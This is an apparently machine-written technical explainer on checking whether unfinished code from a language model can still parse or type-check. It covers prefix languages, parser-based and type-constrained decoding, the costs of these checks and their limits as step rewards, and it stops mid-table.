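# Syntax and type checks on unfinished code: what they rule out and whether they can serve as step rewards

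## What a check on an unfinished program can establish

Software can check a program for some mistakes without running it. A parser checks that the text follows the language's grammar, and in many languages a type checker then looks for operations that do not fit their values, such as an attempt to store a list where the program needs a number. Programmers usually run these checks on finished files, but a language model writes a program from left to right in small pieces, so a tool can also check the unfinished text after each piece. Developers use such checks to block a bad continuation or to report a mistake to the model early, and a training run could reward the model for each step that passes. Whether any of this helps depends on what a pass or a failure proves about an unfinished program.

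### How a model writes code

A language model writes code one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are single characters, and others are whole words or runs of symbols. At each step, the model uses the task description and the code so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token and appends it, repeating until it draws an end marker. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, point out that this procedure does not formally guarantee valid code. The probabilities reflect the programming language's rules only as far as the training examples did.

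A prefix is the program text written so far, starting from the first character. A completion is any text that makes a whole program when appended to the prefix. It cannot change the prefix itself.

A small TypeScript function will serve as the example throughout. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, and the task is to write `maxOf`, which takes a non-empty list of numbers and returns the largest. Here is one correct answer:

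```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let best: number = xs[0];
  for (const x of xs) {
    if (x > best) best = x;
  }
  return best;
}
```

The grammar is the set of rules for which sequences of symbols form a program. One rule requires an expression, something with a value, after `let best =`. The type system assigns a type to every expression and forbids combinations whose types do not fit. In `maxOf`, `xs` has type `number[]` (a list of numbers), so `xs[0]` has type `number` and can be stored in `best`. To apply such rules, a checker must track the names available at each point and their types. This record is the type environment, which Mündler and colleagues write as a collection of pairs (x : T). After the first line of the body, it contains `xs : number[]` and `best : number`, along with `maxOf` itself and built-in names such as `Math`.

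A program is syntactically valid if it obeys the grammar, and type-valid if it also obeys the typing rules. Neither property depends on the task. To check whether a program does its task, programmers write unit tests, each of which runs the program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, `maxOf([3, 7, 2])` should return 7. A program is correct if it does what the task specifies, but in practice researchers count it as correct when it passes the task's tests. Incorrect programs can pass if the tests miss a case, as some wrong versions of `maxOf` would if no test used a list of only negative numbers.

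Developers also usually use tests to compute the reward when they train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome reward scores the finished program, while a process reward scores an intermediate step. A passed check on a prefix is a candidate process reward that takes little compute to obtain.

### The prefix language

In the formal sense a language *L* is just a set of strings, for example all TypeScript programs that parse. Mündler and colleagues define its prefix language as

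Lᵖ = { s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }.

The string s′ may be empty, so every finished program in *L* also belongs to Lᵖ. A string outside Lᵖ is a dead end, meaning that nothing appended to it can produce a program in *L*. A prefix checker decides whether a string is in Lᵖ; Mündler and colleagues call it a completion engine. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining the output of language models, calls strings in Lᵖ "completable" and applies the same definition to any condition on strings.

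An ordinary compiler decides a different question, namely whether s itself is in *L*. Suppose the model has written this much:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let best: number = xs
```

The compiler reports an error because the function has no closing brace. It would also report an error if nothing could complete the last line correctly, so the error alone doesn't show whether the prefix can become a valid program. Even if the missing brace were ignored, a type checker would reject the line for assigning a list of numbers to a variable of type `number`. Yet the line may continue with `[0]`, which would make it valid. To judge the prefix, a checker must work out whether some extension of `xs` has type `number`, which ordinary type checking does not do.

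It is also hard to alter an existing compiler to check prefixes. Mündler and colleagues report that the TypeScript compiler has 427,105 lines of code, and they wrote their own prefix checker for part of the language in 11,249 lines of Python. The alternative is to fill the gaps in the prefix with placeholder code so that an unmodified compiler can process it.

### Why a failed check can prove a prefix lost

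Let *G* be the set of programs that parse, *T* the set of programs that are also well typed, and *C* the set of correct programs for the task at hand. Assume for now that every correct program is well typed. Then *C* lies inside *T* and *T* inside *G*, and the prefix languages nest in the same order:

Cᵖ ⊆ Tᵖ ⊆ Gᵖ.

If a prefix s is in Cᵖ, some s′ completes it to a correct program. That program also parses and is well typed, so s is in Gᵖ and Tᵖ. Therefore, a prefix outside Tᵖ or Gᵖ is outside Cᵖ.

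Cᵖ is the set of recoverable prefixes, those with at least one completion that is a correct program. If a prefix fails an exact check, one that decides membership in Gᵖ or Tᵖ without error, then no completion of it is a correct program.

In the running example, the shortest way to fail the grammar check is this:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let best = ;
```

The semicolon stands where the grammar demands an expression, and nothing that comes later can put one there. The next prefix parses but breaks the typing rules:

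```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let best: number = xs;
```

Before the semicolon, `[0]` could still have followed. The semicolon completes a statement that assigns a list to a number variable, so the prefix is in Gᵖ but not in Tᵖ.

Now take a prefix that passes both checks:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let best: number = 0;
  for (const x of xs) {
    if (x > best) best = x;
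  }
```

The starting value is a mistake. For the list −3, −1, no element exceeds 0, so `best` stays at 0, which is not in the list. This breaks no typing rule, since 0 is a number. The prefix is still recoverable, because the model can continue with `best = xs[0];` and a second loop and return the right answer. But if the next line is `return best;`, the function returns 0 for every list of negative numbers, whatever follows (unless later code outside the function replaces it). A closing brace still completes this longer prefix to a well-typed program, so the prefix is in Tᵖ but not in Cᵖ. The converse is therefore false, and passing the check does not show that a prefix is recoverable.

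The gap between *T* and *C* is wide in practice. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models write TypeScript for HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks. With low sampling randomness and no check during generation, 98.1% of the programs from Qwen-2.5-32B compiled and 82.3% passed all their unit tests. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 91.8% and 35.7%, so more than half of its programs compiled but did not pass.

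The gap between *G* and *T* also matters when deciding whether to check the grammar alone. In the experiments of Mündler and colleagues, syntax errors made up on average 6% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript, and type errors the other 94%. Correct syntax is necessary for a program to compile, but the models they tested nearly always produced it anyway.

### When a failure proves less

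The two-line proof assumes that the checker decides the prefix language of all of *T* and that every correct program belongs to *T*, but either assumption can be false.

Real checkers often cover only part of the language. A failed check then proves that no completion lies in that part, but it doesn't rule out correct programs outside it. The TypeScript checker of Mündler and colleagues leaves out user-defined classes, enums, destructuring assignments, most library imports and calls to functions declared later in the program. It also requires some type annotations that are optional in TypeScript, because generated code often failed to compile without them. Suppose a model starts the body of `maxOf` with `return largest(xs);`, intending to define `largest` later. This is legal TypeScript that a good programmer might write. But the checker accepts only names already in its type environment,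 so it rejects the call before the model has finished writing the name.

Biagiola and colleagues measured how such rejections affect the programs a model generates. They ran this checker in constrained decoding, where a prefix checker decides which next tokens are allowed. The sampler sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero, a step known as masking, and draws another. Across six models, unconstrained generation solved more tasks in nearly every setting. For Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval, again at low randomness, the constraint lowered the share of correct programs from 82.3% to 72.3%. They attribute such losses to false rejections, which push the model onto text it would hardly ever write, where it rambles until it reaches the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. This can explain only part of the drop for Qwen-2.5-32B, because at most 3.5% of its runs hit either limit. Most of the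 ten-point drop therefore comes from programs that ended within the limits and still failed.

Mündler and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same checker, with an average relative gain of 3.5% in correct programs when models wrote code from a task description. To emulate a checker for the full language, however, they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and generated again under the constraint only when compilation failed. The checker was therefore never applied to a good program with a forward call, so it could not wrongly reject one. Their figure is fair evidence of what a checker can do for broken programs, but not of what it does to sound ones. Biagiola and colleagues also tested grammar checkers whose coverage they could vary. With full coverage, the constraint helped by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B one.

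The other assumption is that correct programs are well typed. Whether it holds depends on how the language treats type errors. The blog post *TypeScript's type-independent output* (2016) explains that the JavaScript produced by TypeScript's compiler does not depend on the types, so a program with type errors still yields a runnable file. TypeScript's *noEmitOnError* setting can prevent this, but its documentation page says it is off by default. Python is looser still, since its runtime does not enforce type annotations, according to the reference page *typing*. *Getting started*, the guide to the widely used optional type checker mypy, says users can run their code even when mypy reports errors.

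Under such conditions the ill-typed prefix of `maxOf` is not lost. Let the model continue after `let best: number = xs;` like this:

```ts
  best = xs[0];
  for (const x of xs) {
    if (x > best) best = x;
  }
  return best;
}
```

The type checker reports an error on the first line of the body, but the JavaScript still runs. It overwrites the list with a number before anything uses the list, and it passes every test.

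This can also happen with real model output. Mündler and colleagues show a function `largest_divisor`, written by DeepSeek Coder 33B, that counts down from n − 1 and returns the first number that divides n. It has no `return` after the loop, so TypeScript rejects it because some path through the function ends without returning a number. They describe the function as functionally correct for positive inputs, though strictly this holds only for whole numbers from 2 upwards, since the loop never runs for n = 1. They also say that programs which do not compile are always functionally incorrect. The two statements are compatible if the second is a convention about what counts as correct. A team that refuses to merge code with type errors has adopted that convention, so for that team every correct program is well typed by definition. For a team that only runs the tests, a type failure in Python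 or TypeScript is a good sign of a mistake, but it doesn't prove that the prefix can't be completed into a program that passes.

Syntax leaves much less room for this. The 2016 post notes that TypeScript's compiler can produce output even from a file with syntax errors, but a JavaScript engine still has to parse that output, and it can't parse `let best = ;`.

### The two errors of a checker

A prefix checker can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is the rejection of a prefix that has a valid completion, and a missed dead end is the acceptance of a prefix that has none. Both errors are relative to the language the checker is supposed to enforce. A type checker that accepts `maxOf` with `best` set to 0 and the return statement in place has made no error, because a well-typed completion exists and the checker isn't meant to test whether the function does its task.

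*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) names the properties that rule out these two errors. A checker is complete if it accepts every prefix that has a valid completion, so it never makes a false rejection. It is sound if it accepts only prefixes that have a valid completion, so it never misses a dead end. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. A grammar checker used as a type checker is complete but unsound, because it never rejects a well-typed program but also accepts `let best: number = xs;`. The 2025 TypeScript checker is sound by design but incomplete. A checker with both properties would be exact, and exact checking is undecidable in general for expressive type systems, so designers have to choose which errors to allow.

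Whether soundness or completeness matters more depends on what happens after a rejection. Constrained decoding never revisits a token, so one missed dead end makes everything generated after it useless, and soundness matters more. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead send the compiler's message back to the model and let it rewrite the code. A missed dead end then only causes some delay, because a later check or the final compilation can catch the error, but a false rejection makes the model discard or revise good code in response to a spurious message. They therefore insist on completeness and add soundness where it is easy to achieve. Completeness is also needed to treat a failed check as proof that a prefix cannot be completed, because an incomplete check can also reject prefixes that have a valid completion.

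The literature does not use "soundness" and "completeness" consistently. Biagiola and colleagues follow the usage above. *SynCode* (2024), a grammar-based system, reverses it. Its soundness theorem guarantees that the mask never removes a valid token, and its completeness theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, every token left in the mask keeps the prefix valid. *AGDecode* (2026) also applies "soundness" to rejections, with a theorem that a rejected prefix has no valid completion. Its "completeness" theorem states that every prefix of a valid program passes. If the underlying solver always returns an answer, the two *AGDecode* theorems are equivalent, and neither rules out passing a prefix that has no valid completion.

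| Source | Word for "no false rejections" | Word for "no missed dead ends" |
|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | complete | sound |
| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues | complete | sound |
| Biagiola and colleagues | complete | sound |
| *SynCode* | sound | complete |
| *AGDecode* | sound, and also complete | neither theorem covers it |

A procedure is sound when its positive claims are true. The reversal arises because authors differ over whether the positive claim is "this prefix can still be completed" or "this prefix is dead". *ChopChop* applies the terms to the whole generation procedure, which is sound if every string it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if every string that satisfies the constraint has some chance of being returned. A generator that is sound in this sense can still reach dead ends repeatedly, as long as it returns nothing when it does.

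## Checking that a prefix can still be parsed

Exact checking is routine for syntax, though infeasible for expressive type systems. If a context-free grammar describes the language, an ordinary parser can check the prefix by reading it to the end. If the parser gets there without failing, the prefix belongs to Gᵖ. Otherwise, no continuation can make it syntactically valid.

### How a parser reads a prefix

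A context-free grammar is a list of rules, each giving the parts of one construct. This fragment covers the first line of the body of `maxOf`:

```
Block → { Stmts }
Stmts → Stmt Stmts  or  nothing
Stmt  → let Name : Type = Expr ;
Type  → number
Expr  → Name  or  Numeral  or  Expr [ Expr ]
```

Terminals are the symbols that occur in program text, including punctuation, keywords and the classes Name (`best`, `xs`) and Numeral (`0`). The remaining symbols, such as Stmt and Expr, are nonterminals, which stand for whole constructs.

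An LR parser reads the terminals from left to right and keeps a stack of what it has recognised. It has two moves. It can shift, pushing the next terminal onto the stack, or reduce, replacing the symbols on top of the stack with the nonterminal whose rule they match. A parser generator works out in advance, for every parser state and next terminal, which move to make, and stores the result in a table. An empty entry means a syntax error. Here is the stack for the start of `maxOf`, leaving out the function header:

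| Text read so far | Stack | Terminals that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | `{` | `let`, `}` |
| `{ let best` | `{ let` Name | `:` |
| `{ let best: number =` | `{ let` Name `:` Type `=` | Name, Numeral |
| `{ let best: number = xs` | `{ let` Name `:` Type `=` Name | `[`, `;` |
| `{ let best: number = xs[` | `{ let` Name `:` Type `=` Expr `[` | Name, Numeral |
| `{ let best: number = xs[0` | `{ let` Name `:` Type `=` Expr `[` Numeral | `[`, `]` |
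| `{ let best: number = xs[0]` | `{ let` Name `:` Type `=` Expr `[` Expr `]` | `[`, `;` |

The grammar allows an index only after an expression, so when `[` follows `xs`, the parser reduces Name to Expr before shifting the bracket.

The stack also shows how to finish the program. Every symbol on it belongs to a rule that the parser has begun but not completed. In the fifth row, the index still needs an expression and `]`, the statement needs `;`, and the block needs `}`, so `0]; }` is a completion. The parser shifts a terminal only if an unfinished rule has a place for it, so a completion exists after every shift (provided every nonterminal can produce some text). If the parser gets stuck on a terminal, no program in the grammar begins with the text up to and including that terminal. The parser's moves depend only on the text it has read, so it would get stuck at the same place in any such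 program, but it accepts every program in the grammar. In `let best: number = ;` it fails on the semicolon, the first terminal that rules out every completion.

To find the allowed terminals, a checker can try each one against the table, but it has to carry out any reductions and see whether they lead to a shift. Many parser generators use LALR(1), which merges similar states to keep the table small. After `let best: number = xs`, the merged table has an entry for `]` because a name can come before `]` in other places. The parser reduces `xs` to Expr, finds no move for `]`, and correctly reports an error without shifting it. A developer who reads the allowed terminals straight from the table would include `]` and miss a dead end.

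An Earley parser accepts any context-free grammar, including ambiguous ones that an LR parser cannot handle. For each position in the text it stores a set of items, which are rules with a dot marking how far the parser has got. After `let best: number = xs`, the set includes these three:

```
Expr → Name •
Stmt → let Name : Type = Expr • ;
Expr → Expr • [ Expr ]
```

Three operations build the sets. Predict adds the rules for any nonterminal that comes right after a dot, scan moves the dot over a terminal that matches the text, and complete moves the dot over a nonterminal once one of its rules is finished. The allowed terminals are those right after a dot, here `;` and `[`. In *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) prove that a completion exists exactly when the latest set has a dot before a terminal or a finished rule for the whole program. They first remove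 rules that can never produce finite text, since a dot inside one would wrongly indicate that a completion exists. For ambiguous grammars, the work can grow with the cube of the text length.

PICARD (2021) used such a parser to check database queries while the model wrote them, and Synchromesh (2022) did the same for several small languages. *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) let the model write a whole program first. If the program didn't parse, an Earley parser found the longest valid prefix and the terminals that could follow it. The decoder then used the model's probabilities to pick one of those terminals, and the model continued from there. This needed far fewer calls to a commercial model than checking every token would have.

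### From terminals to model tokens

The tokens a model produces don't line up with the terminals a parser reads. After `function max`, the model might produce the single token `Of(`, which finishes the name `maxOf` and opens the parameter list. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, credit Synchromesh with naming this problem token misalignment and consider it the main source of complexity in grammar-constrained decoding systems.

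The lexer turns characters into terminals. It has a regular expression for each terminal and takes the longest match, so `==` is one operator rather than two equals signs. The last terminal in a prefix is therefore often uncertain. For example, `let` at the end of a prefix may be the keyword or the start of the name `letter`. A checker must allow for both until it sees the next character.

The simplest way to build a mask is to try every token in the vocabulary at each step, but current vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens. Park and colleagues do most of the work before generation starts. For every lexer state and every token, their tool GreatGramma records which sequences of terminals could result, including a terminal that the token leaves unfinished. When the lexer is in the middle of a name, part of the record might look like this:

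| Token | Resulting terminals | After `function max` |
|---|---|---|
| `Of` | Name | allowed |
| `Of(` | Name `(` | allowed |
| `3(` | Name `(` | allowed |
| `Of);` | Name `)` `;` | forbidden |

Thousands of tokens share an entry, since any run of letters continues the name. The parser then checks a modest number of terminal sequences instead of the whole vocabulary. GreatGramma also does many of these checks in advance. If the parser accepts a sequence using only the top of the stack, it will accept it whatever lies below, and if a simplified parser without a stack rejects a sequence, the real one will too. The remaining checks depend on the stack. For example, after `xs[0`, the token `])` is legal in `Math.max(xs[0` but not in `let best: number = xs[0`.

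*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) settles these cases in advance as well. It proves that, for each token, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory) can determine whether the token is legal by reading the stack from the top. The method merges the automata for all tokens into one and stores a finished mask for each possible result. During generation, the checker runs this automaton down the stack once and looks up the mask, so the time depends on the stack's depth but no longer on the vocabulary's size.

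Both methods need a lexer that can decide by looking one character ahead, without consulting the parser. TypeScript breaks this rule in `Array<Array<number>>`, because a lexer that takes the longest match reads the final `>>` as one shift operator, while the parser needs two closing brackets. Park and colleagues describe the same problem for Java, and the Java grammar in their tests avoids it by leaving out generic types. A checker built from that grammar would reject a large share of real Java code, even if its algorithm were exact.

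Software bugs have the same effect. Li and colleagues ran five tools over 1,000 programs per language that a standard parser had accepted, so every rejection was false. Most tools accepted more than 99% of the programs they could process, but Formatron accepted only about 67% of the SQL queries because it rejected column aliases. The team also had to repair the SQL grammar it had inherited for one experiment, which could not parse the `NOT` operator. Anyone adopting a grammar check can run the same test with little effort by feeding the checker existing code token by token and counting rejections.

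### Rules outside the grammar

Some syntax rules don't fit a context-free grammar at all. The best-known case is Python, where indentation marks blocks:

```python
def max_of(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
  return best
```

The last line has two spaces, which match none of the enclosing blocks. A context-free grammar can match opening and closing brackets, but it can't compare arbitrary widths across lines, so Python's lexer compares them. It keeps a stack of widths, which holds 0, 4, 8 and 12 after `best = x`. When a line is indented further than the one before, the lexer pushes the new width and emits an INDENT terminal. When a line is indented less, the lexer pops widths until it finds a match and emits one DEDENT for each width popped. The parser treats the two terminals like brackets.

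A prefix checker for Python has to copy this second stack and wait until a line's indentation is complete before rejecting it. A line that so far consists of two spaces isn't wrong yet, because the next token may add two more. The prefix becomes a dead end only with the `r` of `return`. The checker must also ignore blank lines, comments and line breaks inside brackets. The token tables above assume a lexer with finitely many states, so indentation needs separate treatment. Li and colleagues list Python among their experiments but report results only for Java, Go, SQL and JSON, so their speed figures are only weak evidence about speed on Python.

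In JavaScript and TypeScript, programmers can leave out many semicolons, and the parser inserts one when it meets a terminal that doesn't fit and a line break comes before it. A checker that treats every such mismatch as final would reject a common coding style. JavaScript engines also enforce some rules before running a program that aren't in the grammar. For example, a pure grammar check accepts code that declares `best` twice with `let` in the same block, but no JavaScript engine will run it.

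### Why editor parsers are a poor check

Developers who need a fast parser for unfinished code often first consider one built for editors, such as Tree-sitter. These parsers are incremental, meaning that after an edit anywhere in a file, they reuse the parts of the old syntax tree that the edit did not touch, whereas a prefix checker only has to handle text added at the end.

The more important difference is how they handle errors. An editor must colour and fold code while the programmer is typing, so its parser keeps going after a mistake. It skips symbols or treats a missing one as present, marks the place in the tree, and returns a tree for the whole file. Getting a tree back therefore doesn't show that the prefix can still be completed into valid code. Counting error marks doesn't show this either, because the parser, like a compiler, also reports an error when a valid prefix is only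 missing its closing brace.

A sound check needs the parser without its error recovery step, so that it stops at the first terminal it can't accept. Error recovery looks for a small repair, not for the first impossible terminal, so it can report an error in the wrong place. With an unclosed function, the parser may mark the header at the top of the file as the error. If there is a wrong semicolon in the middle, it may skip a few symbols and mark an error somewhere else. Accepting errors at the very end of the text and rejecting earlier ones therefore works only in simple cases. The tree from an editor parser is still useful for other jobs, such as finding where a statement ends so that a slower check can run there.

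### What the check costs

Park et al. and Li et al. both timed masks for a Java grammar with Llama 3's 128,256-token vocabulary. They used different machines and test programs, but their timings for GreatGramma were similar, at 24.7 and 21.4 milliseconds per step respectively, so their results can be roughly compared.

| Tool | Preparation | Time per mask | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 s | 13.7 s | Park and colleagues |
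| SynCode | 38 min | 49 ms | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 min | 25 ms | Park and colleagues |
| LLGuidance | not reported | 1.4 ms | Li and colleagues |
| Parser stack classification | 7.8 min | 0.0024 ms | Li and colleagues |

Outlines takes 13.7 seconds because it tests tokens one by one at run time. SynCode prepares a table for all terminal sequences up to a fixed length, whereas GreatGramma keeps only the sequences that some token can produce. This makes GreatGramma's preparation 17.71 times faster than SynCode's, averaged over three vocabularies and three languages. LLGuidance, an Earley-based tool, arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens that start with the same characters share a branch, and it skips the whole branch when those characters are illegal.

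Stack classification is 300 to 700 times faster on programming languages than LLGuidance, the best of the older tools in that comparison. However, it requires a grammar that a deterministic parser can handle, and the grammar must be prepared in advance. Preparation took from about 8 minutes for Java to 1.3 hours for SQL and used about 40 to 250 gigabytes of memory. This is needed only once for each pair of grammar and vocabulary, and the compressed result for Java takes 13 megabytes on disk, so one team can prepare it for everyone. A developer who prepares the Java grammar alone, for a model with one billion parameters, makes up the preparation time after about two and a half minutes of generation.

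Whether that speed matters depends on the model. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, models with 3 to 32 billion parameters took 15 to 61 milliseconds per token on one graphics card. LLGuidance's 1.4 milliseconds would add between 2% and 9% to those times, while GreatGramma's 25 milliseconds could more than double the time for the smallest model. Stack classification therefore helps little when one large model serves one user. Li and colleagues found the largest gains with small models and large batches, where the model spends little time on each token.

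All these figures are for complete masks, which mark every token in the vocabulary as allowed or not allowed next. Checking only the text already written takes less computation, because the parser reads the new terminals once and either accepts them or gets stuck. The computation needed is therefore rarely a reason to leave the grammar out of a step check that only reports pass or fail.

### Grammars that grow during generation

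So far the grammar has stayed fixed, but some limits on a program only appear as the model writes. Once it has written `let best`, later expressions may use `best`, and the grammar can express this with a new rule that lists `best` among the declared names. The new rule may change how the parser should have read earlier text, so the simple solution is to rebuild the parser and reread the prefix.

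Hua and colleagues avoid this with GramDelta, which keeps all the Earley sets for the prefix. When a rule for a nonterminal arrives, GramDelta looks up the positions where a dot comes before that nonterminal, adds the new item there, and computes only the items that follow from it. They prove that this gives the same result as a full rebuild. With prefixes of about 8,000 tokens and 32 updates, an update took about 3.8 milliseconds, compared with about 42 for a rebuild with the same engine. Total generation time was 2.4% to 10.0% longer than without any check, depending on the model.

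The advantage depends on how many earlier positions a new rule affects. When it affected all of them, GramDelta was only 1.77 times as fast as a rebuild. With few or no updates, tools that prepare a fixed grammar were faster. GramDelta can add rules but not remove them. In `maxOf`, the name `x` exists only inside the loop, but the rule that permits it stays in the grammar after the loop ends. Unless the developer gives each block its own set of names, the checker will miss the dead end created by using `x` after the loop.

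### Text with several gaps

Not every model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order, and some coding assistants fill several holes in an existing file. The unfinished text then consists of fixed pieces with gaps between them:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number { ▢ return ▢; }
```

A parser stack doesn't help here, because the parser would have to continue past a gap of unknown content. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) instead uses the set of all texts that contain the fixed pieces in the right order, with anything in between. A finite automaton can recognise this set, and the checker then checks whether the grammar allows any text in it.

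The method combines the grammar with the automaton. For a nonterminal A and automaton states p and q, it forms a new symbol (p, A, q), which stands for all texts that A can produce and that take the automaton from p to q. A rule A → B C becomes (p, A, q) → (p, B, r)(r, C, q) for every state r. A valid filling exists exactly when a symbol for the whole program, from the first state to an accepting one, can produce some text. The combined grammar can be very large, since the number of rules grows with the cube of the number of states. The search therefore starts from single terminals, builds up only symbols that can produce text, and stops as soon as it builds one of these whole-program symbols.

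A pass is weaker evidence for code with gaps than for a prefix. The check allows gaps of any length, while a diffusion model often has a fixed number of blanks to fill, so the check can miss dead ends. More gaps also leave more ways to make a bad piece valid. For example, the text in one gap could open a string that includes the piece after it.

The team tested the method on short C++ tasks with four diffusion models. Without constraints, between 11.0% and 40.5% of the programs had valid syntax. Rejecting bad insertions raised the range only to 19.0% to 58.7%, because many runs hit the limit on length or on rejected proposals. When the system completed those runs with any text that satisfied the grammar, more than 99% of programs were valid, but this seldom made the failed programs correct. For DiffuCoder, the best of the four at solving the tasks, it raised the share of programs with valid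 syntax from 54.7% to 99.7% and the share passing the tests from 13.7% to 14.8%.

The median extra time was 30% for the diffusion models and 125% for ordinary models filling holes. For the ordinary models, it rose from 67% with one hole to 205% with three.

### Mistakes that parse

The Go experiments of Li and colleagues show that a grammar check may make little difference to left-to-right generation. When each model always took its most likely allowed token, it solved the same share of HumanEval tasks with and without the grammar (5.6%, 8.8% and 0.6% for the three models). Li and colleagues report improved results on all three sets of tasks, but the gains came mostly when they sampled several programs per task, and most were below one percentage point. All three models were small, and small models are the most likely to need help with syntax.

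A grammar leaves out most of what a compiler checks, and type errors far outnumber syntax errors in generated TypeScript. Suppose the model ends `maxOf` with `return bset;` instead of `return best;`. The lexer turns both `best` and `bset` into the terminal Name, so the parser receives the same input either way. A growing grammar could catch this error because it can list the declared names.

Wrong arguments are harder to catch. `Math.max(xs)` passes a list to a function that takes separate numbers, but the grammar allows any expression between the brackets. To reject the call, a checker needs the type of `xs` and the types that `Math.max` accepts. Even then, it can't reject the call before the closing bracket, because `Math.max(xs` could still continue with `[0]`.

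A missing return is not a syntax error. If the model closes the body of `maxOf` straight after the loop, every bracket matches and every statement is complete. The grammar allows a function body to contain any list of statements, including an empty one. The TypeScript compiler rejects the function because its header declares a number return type. Once the model writes the closing brace, no continuation can make the program compile, and the header may be many lines above that brace.

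## Checking that a prefix can still be well typed

To reject that brace, a checker has to store the return type from the header until the body ends, along with the type of every name declared in between. Mündler and colleagues built such a checker and used it in constrained decoding, a combination they call type-constrained decoding. They define it for a small language with numbers, strings, booleans, functions, blocks and conditionals, and prove that for this language it rejects every prefix that can't be completed into a well-typed program. They then extend it to a large part of TypeScript, relying on about four hundred unit tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler instead of a proof.

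### An automaton that always has a way out

The checker is an automaton, a collection of states with rules for moving between them. It reads the program one character at a time. A character can lead from one state to several others or to none, so the automaton tracks a set of current states, one for each way of reading the text so far. It accepts a program if at least one of the states it reaches at the end is an accepting state.

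In an ordinary automaton, reaching a state doesn't prove that the program can be finished, because there may be no path from that state to an accepting one. Mündler and colleagues therefore require the prefix property, which says that from every state the automaton can reach, some further text leads to an accepting state. They call an automaton with this property a prefix automaton. Let γ(s) be the set of states after reading s, and L(A) the set of programs the automaton accepts. Then

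s is in L(A)ᵖ exactly when γ(s) is not empty.

If the automaton accepts some completion of s, it must be in at least one state after reading s, so γ(s) isn't empty. Conversely, if γ(s) contains a state, the prefix property guarantees that some text completes s. The check therefore only requires reading the prefix and seeing whether any state is left.

What the check proves depends on how L(A) compares with *T*, the set of well-typed programs. Mündler and colleagues built the automaton so that L(A) contains only programs in *T*, but not all of them. The checker therefore rejects every prefix that cannot be completed into a well-typed program, along with some that can.

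Small automata combine into larger ones. For example, chaining automata for `let`, a new name, a colon, a type and a semicolon gives an automaton for a declaration. The chain keeps the prefix property as long as each part accepts at least one string. Otherwise, the automaton could enter a part it could never leave. Because the automaton reads characters, it works with any model's vocabulary and needs no token tables.

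### What the states remember

Each state of the automaton carries the type environment at that point in the program. Where an expression may contain a name, the automaton accepts only names in that environment. Biagiola and colleagues show the effect on a HumanEval solution that calls a helper, `isPalindrome`, before defining it. The checker accepts `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts with those letters, but rejects the `P`. Under the constraint, the model wrote `isNaN` instead, and the program compiled but was wrong.

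When a block ends, the automaton restores the environment from before the block. In `maxOf`, the loop variable `x` goes out of scope after the loop, so the checker catches a later use of it. A grammar that can only grow would miss this error.

Inside a function body, the state also records the declared return type and whether every path so far has returned. If the model tries to close `maxOf` right after the loop, some path still lacks a return, so the automaton rejects the brace and the model has to write another statement. This can't create a dead end, because the model can always write `return` followed by a literal of the right type. For `maxOf`, `return 0;` would do, so the completion that the proof relies on may be a useless program.

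### The types an unfinished expression can take

Expressions are harder to check because the context often requires a particular type. After `let best: number =`, the checker has to decide whether the text so far can still become an expression of type `number`. The model can finish the current piece, such as a half-written name, or add an extension, which is a binary operator, a member access such as `.length`, a function call or, in the TypeScript version, array indexing. Finishing a piece can give it only a few possible types, but the model can keep adding extensions forever, so the checker handles the two separately.

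It starts with the derivable types, those the expression can have once the current piece is finished and before any extension. Suppose the environment contains only `x : number` and `xy : string`:

| Unfinished expression | Derivable types | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | number, string | the name may be `x` or become `xy` |
| `xy` | string | no longer name starts with `xy` |
| `42` | number | more digits still give a number |
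| `"ab` | string | only the rest of the string is missing |
| `xy.len` | number | `length` is the only string member that starts this way |
| `x >` | boolean | a comparison gives a boolean whatever number follows |

For an open bracket, as in `(x`, the derivable types are all those that the contents could reach with extensions of their own.

### Searching the graph of types

The checker then asks whether extensions can lead from a derivable type to the required one. Mündler and colleagues treat this as a search through a graph. Each node is a type, and an edge runs from T to S if some extension turns an expression of type T into one of type S. Addition, for example, gives an edge from `number` back to `number`. The search goes depth first from the current type T to the goal type G:

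```
reachable(T, G):
  if T = G: return yes
  if T was visited before: return no
  mark T as visited
  for each extension that turns T into some type S:
    if prune(T, G, S): skip this S
    if reachable(S, G): return yes
  return no
```

Their main example comes from an MBPP task, a function that tests whether a text contains an integer. (MBPP is another standard set of small programming tasks.) The model has written this much:

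```ts
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number(text)` returns a number, so `num` has type `number`, but `parseInt` takes a string as its first argument. Here are five ways to continue:

| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | no variable is called `number` |
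| `()` | accept | reject | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accept | reject | the first argument would be a number |
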